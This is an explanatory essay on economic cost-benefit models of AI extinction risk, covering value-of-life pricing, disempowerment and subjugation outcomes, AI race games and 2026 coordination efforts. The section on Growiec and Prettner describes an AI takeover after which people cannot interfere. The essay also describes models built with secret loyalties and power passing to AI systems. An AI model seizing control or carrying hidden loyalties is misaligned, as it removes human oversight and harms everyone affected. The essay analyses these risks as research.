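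That veto would also have victims, since people with diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to a delay. Critics can answer that imposing a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one, a distinction most legal systems make in some form. But this is an argument about rights and duties, and critics who make it would have to justify the delay to those patients without relying on a common price.

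Refusing to trade extinction risk against other goods has odd results if taken literally. *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, an essay on asteroid defense, considers the idea that humanity's value, at least to humans, is infinite, and notes that cost-benefit analysis begins to break down under that assumption. Every option that leaves some chance of extinction then has an infinite expected loss, so a planner has no basis for preferring a 1% risk to a 10% one. A planner who instead minimized extinction risk first, and used consumption only to break ties, would give up all future growth to reduce the probability of extinction by one in a billion.

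A more plausible position is that people may accept a small risk of extinction in exchange for benefits, but not a large risk. The planner with γ = 2 behaves similarly, but only because well-being has a ceiling, and would accept a larger risk if AI also offered longer lives. Someone who thinks nobody has the right to gamble with humanity would still refuse.

Defenders of pricing reply that governments routinely trade lives for money when they decide how safe to make a road. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner applied the same reasoning to extinction in 2004. According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, his rule of thumb was to invest as much in prevention as the cost of a disaster multiplied by its probability. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids. At $10 million per American life and Chevalier's figure of 1 in 700,000 a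 year for an impact that could end civilization, Posner's rule gives nearly $5 billion a year. This is the most that removing the whole risk could be worth, not a budget, but it suggests that $4 million was far too little.

In 2007, Jason Matheny avoided putting a price on life by dividing the cost of asteroid defense by the life-years it could be expected to save. He got about $2.50 per life-year, which a government can compare with the cost of saving a life-year in a hospital. But Shulman and Thornley object to counting the lives of distant generations while applying the spending limits of ordinary health policy. They argue that if governments funded everything that passed such a test, most citizens would find the cost unacceptable.

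Shulman and Thornley therefore count mainly the deaths of people who are already alive, and treat the total as a lower bound on the loss. They estimate that measures costing under $400 billion would be worth at least $646 billion to Americans at $7 million per life, with about 80% of that benefit going to people alive today. At a lower value of $100,000 per year of life, the benefit falls to about $412 billion, which barely exceeds the cost. Both benefit figures depend on Shulman and Thornley's own judgment that the measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They also consider this approach more democratic than one that puts overwhelming weight on future generations, because citizens would pay little more than they would choose to pay for their own safety.

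This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to buy more protection. If the deaths alone justify the cost, any further loss from extinction only strengthens the case, and nobody has to settle what humanity's future is worth. The reply is much less helpful to a government deciding whether to accept the risk from AI in return for growth, because leaving out part of the loss makes the break-even risk too high. In the running example, a planner could then accept a risk of at most 14.3%. A risk of 20% would be too high, but 5% might also be too high once the rest of the loss is counted.

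## Outcomes between extinction and prosperity

In the basic models, building AI ends in one of two ways: everyone dies or everyone gets richer. Lashkari writes both of Jones's models in this form. A planner chooses an action, a, to maximize

π(a) · u(catastrophe) + (1 − π(a)) · u(no catastrophe)

where π(a) is the probability of an existential catastrophe. The action is how intensively to use AI in the growth model, and how much to invest in safety in the spending model. Lashkari then asks about existential catastrophes that do not end in death. His examples are mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfillment that people find in work.

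Other outcomes are also neither extinction nor prosperity. People could gradually lose control of their institutions to AI systems, or a disaster could kill many people but leave survivors. AI could bring modest growth and modest harm. Some imaginable futures are so bad that extinction would have been better. Some of these outcomes may be more likely than extinction.

### A third state in the running example

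Suppose that AI could also lead to permanent subjugation, in which people survive but never again have a say in how they live. Give this a 10% probability and a score of 3, halfway between extinction and life today. The chance of unlimited consumption for everyone is then 90% minus the extinction risk, and going ahead is worth

(0.9 − δ) × 7 + 0.1 × 3

Holding back is still worth 6. The two options break even when δ is 8.6%, down from 14.3% in the two-state version. If subjugation scores −3, which makes it worse than death, the break-even risk falls to zero.

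| Chance of subjugation | Score 6 (as good as today) | Score 3 | Score 0 (as bad as extinction) | Score −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 2.9% | refuse | refuse |

Each percentage point of probability given to subjugation lowers the break-even risk by (7 − s)/7 points, where s is the score for subjugation. The reduction is 0.57 points at a score of 3 and 1.43 points at a score of −3.

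The utility function is little help in choosing s. In the formula 7 − 1/c, someone who lives on a quarter of today's consumption scores 3, and someone who lives on a tenth scores −3. But subjugated people need not be poor. A person with ten times today's consumption and no political rights scores 6.9, the same as a free person with the same consumption, so the modeler has to get a lower score for subjugation from outside the formula.

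Tyranny is also possible without AI. If the world without AI carries the same 10% chance of subjugation at a score of 3, holding back is worth 5.7 instead of 6, and the break-even risk goes back up to 12.9%. The result depends mostly on how much AI adds to the danger, so the case for a lower threshold depends on some mechanism by which AI makes subjugation more likely.

### Losing influence in a growing economy

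*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labor have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which has given them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights.

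If AI replaces human labor, most income stops going to workers. Households then have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what households want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Firms that insist on human decisions fall behind competitors that do not. People could try to use the law to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from replacing them would have more and more money to influence it.

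Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss, and GDP would boom in both. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people may stay as well off as they are now, or become richer, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them.

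This matters for the growth figures in a cost-benefit model. Jones's log-utility planner runs the AI for 40 years at 10% growth, which multiplies output 55-fold. If consumers' share of GDP fell from 70% to 1.3% over that period, human consumption would be no higher than at the start. A modeler who enters the growth of human consumption rather than output can represent absolute disempowerment as a fall in c, but relative disempowerment still looks like a gain because c rises.

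*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a mechanism but gives no probability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also require voters to give up their influence while they still have enough to object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The first point is persuasive about the direction of the process, but it doesn't establish how fast or how far the process would go.

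Power could also pass to a small group of people. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar describes how a group might use AI to seize existing institutions, grow rich enough to bypass them, or control what everyone else knows. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and military AI could remove that need. A head of state might command systems trained to obey one person instead of the law. A company might build secret loyalties into its models, and later generations could inherit them. Hackers might also take over many military systems at once.

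Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that a group that controlled one government would still be far from controlling the world. Some trends could also spread power more widely. If competition among AI companies stays strong, ordinary customers will get ever better models, and AI could make direct democracy and public scrutiny easier.

Hadshar also describes a fictional scenario in which the American economy triples by 2035, while executives of two AI companies steer the government through the systems that draft its proposals and evaluate its options. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters who go along with such an arrangement because they are getting rich. If consumption tripled along with the economy, well-being in the running example would rise to 6.67. The planner in the two-state model would also accept the arrangement for the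 added wealth, even at a 10% risk of extinction.

### Growth that most people do not share

Even if nobody loses political power, a model with one average consumer can hide who gains. If a hundred people each consume one unit, and AI multiplies total consumption by ten but one person gets the entire increase, average consumption rises to 10. The formula converts this into a rise from 6 to 6.9 points, which gives a break-even risk of 13%. Scoring each person separately gives an average of only 6.01, because 99 people still have 6 points and the hundredth cannot have more than 7. The break-even risk is then 0.17%.

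Most people could also end up worse off than before. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) assumes a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper, and Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a preface. The paper is meant to explain the high price of AI stocks, which people may buy as partial insurance against losing their income to AI. They can't fully insure themselves because the founders' stakes in AI companies are not for sale.

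With Chen's figures, the average consumer's score in the running example rises from 6 to 6.33, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 5.3%. The typical household's score falls to 5.67, so that household would reject the AI even if it carried no extinction risk.

One reply is that a government can share the gains afterwards. Chen argues that if growth is explosive enough, even very wasteful redistribution works, because there is so much to redistribute. The example with a hundred people supports this. If the government takes half of the rich person's gain and wastes four-fifths of what it takes, the remainder still nearly doubles everyone else's consumption, and the break-even risk rises from 0.17% to 7.4%.

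So the same technology, with the same total output, can justify very different risks depending on whether a tax spreads the gains. By using the average, Jones in effect assumes that it will. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, since people whose labor nobody needs may be unable to make a government share the money.

Income is also only part of what people get from work. If public benefits exactly replaced every lost wage, consumption would stay the same and the formula would show no loss, even if people missed their jobs. Lashkari's example of lost fulfillment concerns this possibility.

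### Survivors, disappointing futures and worse

In his lecture on extinction, published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh multiplies each year's well-being by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. In this formula, an ordinary disaster is a temporary fall in consumption. Leigh adds that a disaster that rules out recovery could belong with extinction, but the survival term would still be 1 because people would still be alive. He also warns that superintelligence could concentrate power so much that normal political correction stops working, and the formula has no term for that either.

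Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves survivors, and both from permanent disempowerment, which they think could coexist with material prosperity. They also explain why a claim of extinction needs more support than a claim of disaster. Because people live in many places and circumstances, someone who predicts that everyone will die has to show why rescue, adaptation and recovery would fail everywhere.

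A disaster with survivors can change the planner's decision. In 2022, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 12%, which leaves roughly 9% for catastrophes with survivors. Suppose such a catastrophe kills 30% of people and the rest go on living as they do today. The average score is then 4.2, counting the dead as zero, and the break-even extinction risk in the running example falls from 14.3% to 10.7%.

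The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that even if humanity survives without a disaster, its future will probably be only "a small fraction as good as it could have been". In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future by multiplying the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century by the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then achieve 10% of what is possible, the product is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, as would improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential.

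This could make the two-state model overstate or understate how much risk is worth taking. If AI left people rich under bad institutions, a score of 7 would be too high. But if the future without AI is also likely to be mediocre, extinction would destroy less than the model assumes, and AI could justify a larger risk if it made a much better future likely. The direction of the error depends on how AI affects people's values and institutions, which consumption does not measure.

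Modelers can score a terrible future as low as they like. In the running example, a 1% chance of a future that scores −93 reduces the break-even extinction risk to zero. Kulveit and colleagues give one reason to take terrible futures seriously. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that destroyed their own communities tended to die out. An ideology that AI systems could spread and maintain would not have this limit. This argument makes lasting cruelty more conceivable, but it doesn't help a modeler choose between a score of −3 and one of −93.

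### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner have the fullest reply from within economic modeling. In their probability tree, the path to either disaster or explosive growth runs through an AI takeover, after which people can no longer interfere. They describe five ways in which a takeover could go wrong:

- The AI has no concern for human consumption and uses the world's resources for something else, so people die at once.
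- Its goals include most of what people need but leave out something vital, such as fresh water or breathable air. People die when the AI finds a way to stop providing it.
- Its goals include something that turns out to be deadly, such as a new addictive drug.
- It pursues the right goals at first, but rapid growth has side effects that it fails to correct, so the danger mounts over time.
- It stops working after people have come to depend on it, and they may be unable to rebuild what they need.

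They then calculate what a planner would accept. Their preferred case has a curvature, γ, of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. Consumption grows by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% without one. The last column of the table repeats their calculation but sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, as in Jones's models.

| What happens after the takeover | Published result | With Jones's value of life |
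|---|---|---|
| Extinction is certain, but comes later | acceptable after 196 years or more | acceptable after 63 years or more |
| Extinction may happen at once | risk of up to 0.28% | risk of up to 16% |
| Extinction may happen after 50 years | risk of up to 1.2% | risk of up to 68% |

If the annual risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, extinction is eventually certain, and in the model the planner should never go ahead. Under log utility, the planner is far more willing to gamble and accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction. Even so, this planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of extinction at takeover. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, that sacrifice is equivalent to delaying the boom by only about seven years.

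The published thresholds in the table are so low mainly because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point, the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. At γ = 1.5, their formula for well-being is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), where C is consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results follow if C is about 47,000 today, as it would be if they entered annual consumption in dollars and set the zero point at one dollar a year. Life today would then already have 99.5% of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring, so hardly any risk would be worth taking. A year of life would be worth about 430 times annual consumption. Matching Jones's figure of six times requires a C of 16, which makes the acceptable risks more than fifty times larger. The choice of zero point therefore affects the thresholds far more than the choice between immediate and delayed extinction does.

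The scenarios improve on Jones's models by allowing for prosperity that ends in disaster decades later, but they add less to the range of outcomes. The tree has separate branches for a world without such AI and for one in which people keep control of it and growth speeds up somewhat, yet the welfare calculations use 1.75% growth for both. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as part of "doom" and score it at zero, like extinction. They mention lost agency, lost social ties and life in a dystopia among the mounting side effects of growth, but their calculation treats all of these as a yearly chance of a zero score.

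They assume that consumption never falls below the level at which life is worth nothing, so no outcome can score below zero either. Their calculations also leave out inequality, accidents, and deliberate misuse by people. They think the total danger is greater than their results suggest because accidents and misuse are left out. That is right if the world without AI stays as they describe it, but leaving out misuse also excludes the coups and power grabs that Hadshar describes.

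### More outcomes, more unknown numbers

Every outcome a modeler adds needs a probability and a score. Growiec and Prettner's tree requires four probabilities, and they know of no expert who has estimated them. They choose values that roughly reproduce well-known overall estimates of doom. If all four are 50%, the probability of doom is 19% and that of the best outcome, a safe growth explosion, is 6%. Another of their sets gives doom 15% and the best outcome 65%. An expert's estimate of doom alone could fit either set, though a planner would value the two futures very differently.

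Surveys also combine outcomes. The 5% estimate that AI researchers gave in 2023 covered both extinction and severe disempowerment. In the running example, it uses up five points of the planner's tolerance if it is all extinction, but fewer than three if it is all disempowerment with a score of 3.

A model that omits subjugation still relies on a guess about it, although a critic can reasonably say that including it only adds more guesses. When subjugation is left out, it is either given a probability of zero or, if the subjugated are rich, counted as prosperity. Few people who have thought about the question would choose either assumption.

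The missing outcomes also matter when a planner compares policies. In Hadshar's story, the US government puts all American AI development under a single council because it fears losing to China. Suppose that a similar measure, adopted for safety, lowered the extinction risk from 8% to 5% but raised the chance of subjugation from 4% to 10%. In a model with only extinction and prosperity, the measure is clearly good, and refining the extinction estimate would not reveal the problem. If the model includes subjugation with a score of 3, the measure does slightly more harm than good, because the 6-point rise in subjugation is as bad as a 3.4-point rise in extinction risk, and the measure lowers extinction risk by only 3 points.

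A planner can limit the extra guesswork by calculating how large an omitted risk would have to be to change the decision. If the extinction risk is 5%, the planner in the running example goes ahead unless the chance of subjugation is above 16% at a score of 3, or above 6.5% at a score of −3. A planner who puts that chance at 1% can go ahead without settling how bad subjugation is, unless its score could be below −58. If the estimate is 10%, the planner has to judge whether permanent subjugation is better or worse than death, because the choice to go ahead depends on whether the score is above 0.5.

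## One decision-maker or many rivals

Every calculation so far has assumed a single decision-maker. Jones's planner decides for all of humanity whether to build the AI, and in the safety-spending paper a single "representative agent" decides how much everyone pays. In reality, several companies and governments make these decisions separately. Each keeps much of the gain from its own AI but shares the risk of extinction with everyone else. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending, and suggests that each national government could do it on behalf of its citizens. This is a natural use of the model, but advice that suits a single planner can have bad results when several governments follow it at once.

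### A race between two countries

In the running example, life today scores 6, unlimited consumption 7 and extinction 0. Suppose two countries can each deploy an AI that gives its own citizens unlimited consumption, and each deployment adds an independent 10% risk of killing everyone in both countries. The table gives country A's score first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
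|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 5.4, 6.3 |
| A deploys | 6.3, 5.4 | 5.67, 5.67 |

A country that deploys alone has a 90% chance of scoring 7, so its expected score is 6.3. The other country bears the same risk but stays at 6 if it survives, so its expected score drops to 5.4. If both deploy, humanity's chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and each country's expected score is 0.81 × 7 = 5.67.

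Country A does better by deploying whether or not B deploys. It gets 6.3 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 5.67 instead of 5.4 if B deploys. The same goes for B, so both deploy and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments judge the danger correctly, but each ignores the harm to the other. A country that deploys alone gains 0.3 points and lowers its neighbor's score by 0.6.

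A planner in charge of both countries would build one AI and share it, because the 10% risk is below the break-even risk of 14.3%. Everyone would then score 6.3. The two rivals build two AIs, which raises the risk to 19%, more than the planner would accept.

With two rival countries, each deploys its AI whenever that AI's risk of causing extinction is below 14.3%, but both would be better off if neither deployed once the risk exceeds 7.4%. With five rivals, the 7.4% threshold falls to 3%, while each country still deploys at any risk below 14.3%. If all five deploy AIs that each carry a 10% risk, the combined risk of extinction is 41% and each country's expected payoff is 4.1.

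These numbers depend on the risks being independent. If both countries train their AIs in the same way, a flaw in one is probably also in the other. In the extreme case where the two AIs fail together or not at all, the total risk stays at 10%, and racing gives each country 6.3. Racing leaves them worse off than holding back only if the second AI adds more than 4.3 percentage points to the risk.

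### When losing is worse than holding back

The loser in this example keeps today's standard of living, but people who argue for racing usually expect something worse. Suppose the loser ends up subjugated, with a score of 3, and each AI carries a 20% risk. A lone deployer now gets 5.6, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to go first. But if one deploys, the other gets 2.4 by holding back and 4.48 by joining in. Each country therefore does best by matching the other, but should hold back only if it is at least 84% sure that the other will.

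This is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and some AI executives describe their position similarly. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, also disputes the usual picture and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

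In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that once the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions building it, and why some ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

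How much a higher risk of catastrophe deters competitors depends on the value of second place. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly the whole prize, and a higher risk widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss. A simple version of this arises in the running example if losing scores 0, the same as extinction. Deploying is then the best reply to a rival who deploys, however high the risk, as long as death is not certain.

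### Information and the number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI races that economists still cite. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

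Suppose the teams know nothing about ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more than losing. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a more dangerous AI. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (e · n)

with full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as rivals become more numerous or more hostile, and rises when ability matters more than cutting corners.

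The next table applies their formulas to bitter rivals (e = 1) when the range of ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing more about teams' abilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when rivals are less hostile and ability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own. With hostility (e) and the importance of ability (μ) both at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67% if they know everyone's ability and 78% if they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce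 the danger if each knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats four others.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that developers who fall behind cut corners on safety. Human players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option. However, the researchers varied the players' private risk, so the result is weaker evidence of how people behave when everyone shares the danger.

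Later work reaches a more favorable view of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment and can react to each other, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured against a top speed of 1 for AI development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike. If that happens at a constant rate λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

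- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. This is the profit growth that both give up by slowing down together, and it is worth more to them than the safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed no longer holds up as an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows would gain by slowing for a while.
- Between the two, both racing and pacing can last, and the firms prefer pacing.

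In the middle range, each firm can keep to the safe pace because it expects its rival to race if it cheats. This threat works only if cheating is visible. A firm that can hide its newest models for a period L builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and if L is long enough, cheating becomes the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten that period. Anthropic plans to give several outside evaluation organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

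The two views of information are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is gives a team a reason to cut corners, while knowing what the rival is doing lets the team match its restraint. But knowing what a rival is doing can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, faster detection also means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At middling levels of trust, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

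*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap between racing and a common rule. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. It keeps the earlier assumption of a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power used to improve AI | Months taken | Catastrophe risk |
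|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| One lab restrained, two rivals free | 0.06% and 35% | varies by lab | 57% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan holds the industry's total danger at any given pace constant as labs join, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from incentives. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month adds 33 times as much safety as the common rule requires. Most of that difference comes from competition for commercial leadership, and a smaller part comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates.

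The direction of these results is more believable than the percentages, which depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest effect so that three labs would race at a pace chosen in advance. If the contest is half as decisive, the racing risk falls from 75% to 49%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction.

### Free-riding on safety

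Spending on safety research has the same structure as the decision to deploy. A country that makes AI less likely to cause extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier sees this pattern in asteroid defense, where the American and European space agencies account for nearly all world spending. In the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

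Spending $100 billion, Jones's figure, pays off for the United States if it lowers extinction risk by 0.003 percentage points. For the same spending to pay off, a country with a tenth of the population and the same value of life would need a reduction of 0.03 points. A company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own value would need 10 points, more than 3,000 times the reduction the United States needs.

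Chevalier's second concern is that other countries might respond to caution by taking more risk. If rich countries pay for safety research, others can free-ride on it, but the research still helps. If rich countries instead restrict their own AI, countries that need the economic gains more urgently may push ahead and undo part of the benefit. Jones's formula supports the concern about these countries' motives, since it gives poorer people more reason to accept the risk.

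Rivals may not speed up when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too. When one of three labs in Gan's model cuts back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. When one lab cuts back a lot, its rivals slow down, but the industry's risk falls only 27% as much as it would if the same limit applied to all three.

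Jones doesn't claim that rivals would reach the planner's solution. In the conclusion of the safety-spending paper, Jones mentions the "huge externalities" of AI labs' work, meaning harms to other people, and calls the outcome without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but leaves the question for later work.

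### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

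The suit raises a real difficulty because companies competing on price also face a prisoner's dilemma, and the public benefits when they can't agree to keep prices high. Antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from escaping that dilemma. A joint slowdown could protect the public from a shared danger, but it could also protect the leading companies' profits. Gan would treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model doesn't prove an exemption harmless.

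The agreements that companies did sign do not address speed. On September 29, the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers, including Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits their companies to internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties. In Gan's model, audits that led every racing lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Among the models above, these absences look most serious in Gan's, where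 most of the danger remains if even two labs are unrestrained.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closer to proposing a common rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which labs could raise as safeguards improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring capability partly by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

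Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could stay under the limit and put its effort into that stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates from openly available models that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, though the estimate may not hold for the leading companies' models.

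Within about two weeks, two leading rivals had each given the other information that companies normally guard. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this was progress on the condition that makes restraint possible, but no lab had yet accepted a limit that would make it lose its place in the race.

### The planner's answer as a benchmark

Defenders of the planner models can accept all of this. Judging how badly a race turns out requires a good outcome to compare it with, and the planner models provide one. In the two-country example, the race leaves each country at 5.67, compared with 6 if both hold back and 6.3 if they share one AI. Each country should therefore give up at most 0.33 points for an agreement to hold back, or 0.63 for an agreement to share. The comparison also helps set a tax. A country gains at most 0.3 points by deploying its own AI, so any tax above that, in the same units, would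 make holding back the better choice.

This is a good defense when someone can act on the answer for everybody, such as a government that regulates all the labs in a race or states negotiating a treaty. Even then, the result depends on whose welfare the benchmark includes. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and leaves out what customers and the rest of humanity could gain or lose, so perfectly coordinated labs could still take more risk than Jones's planner would.

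The benchmark can mislead an actor who controls only part of the risk. Each government in the two-country example could enter the 10% risk from its own AI and correctly find that it is below the break-even risk of 14.3%. If both then deploy, the total risk is 19%. Entering the total risk wouldn't fix the calculation, because a government can't remove its rival's 10% by holding back. It needs to know how its own choice changes the total, including by changing what its rival does. If its rival deployed, a government that cares equally about both countries would still hold back, since this raises their combined score from 11.34 to 11.7, but a government that cares only about its own citizens would lose 0.27 points by holding back.

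Advice to hold back can also mislead. In the version where the loser is subjugated and each AI carries a 20% risk, a planner would reject the AI, because even one shared system is worth only 5.6. But a country that is 70% sure its rival will hold back can expect 4.9 from holding back and 5.3 from deploying. If inspections made it 90% sure, holding back would be worth 5.6 and deploying 5.5. The inspections would change the decision without making the AI safer, but they would have no value in a model with only one decision-maker.

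## Learning, irreversibility and the value of waiting

The basic models leave out the option to wait, which even a planner with no rivals has. Jones's planner decides once and for all. But a government could hold back this year and go ahead next year, while it could never undo an extinction. Delay therefore has extra value if people may learn in the meantime how dangerous the AI is.

Economists use the term option value for the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The usual starting points are two papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A government that preserves an old forest can still clear it later, but one that clears it can't get it back. The papers showed that a planner who considers only the average of the possible benefits, and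 ignores what people may learn later, will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

Whether waiting is cautious depends on what is being delayed. In climate policy, waiting for better information usually means continuing to emit carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favor early action. With AI, waiting to regulate and waiting to deploy are opposite policies, and the models below mostly concern waiting to deploy.

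### Waiting in the running example

Suppose the one-time extinction risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and a period of study would reveal which. Deploying now carries an average risk of 10%, so it is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Never deploying is worth 6. A planner who waits will deploy if the risk is zero, for a value of 7. If the risk is 20%, deploying would be worth only 5.6, so the planner will not deploy and will get 6. Waiting is therefore worth 6.5, the average of 7 and 6.

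The cost is that people stay at 6 while the study goes on. If the waiting period accounts for a share w of all discounted future value, waiting is worth

6w + 6.5(1 − w)

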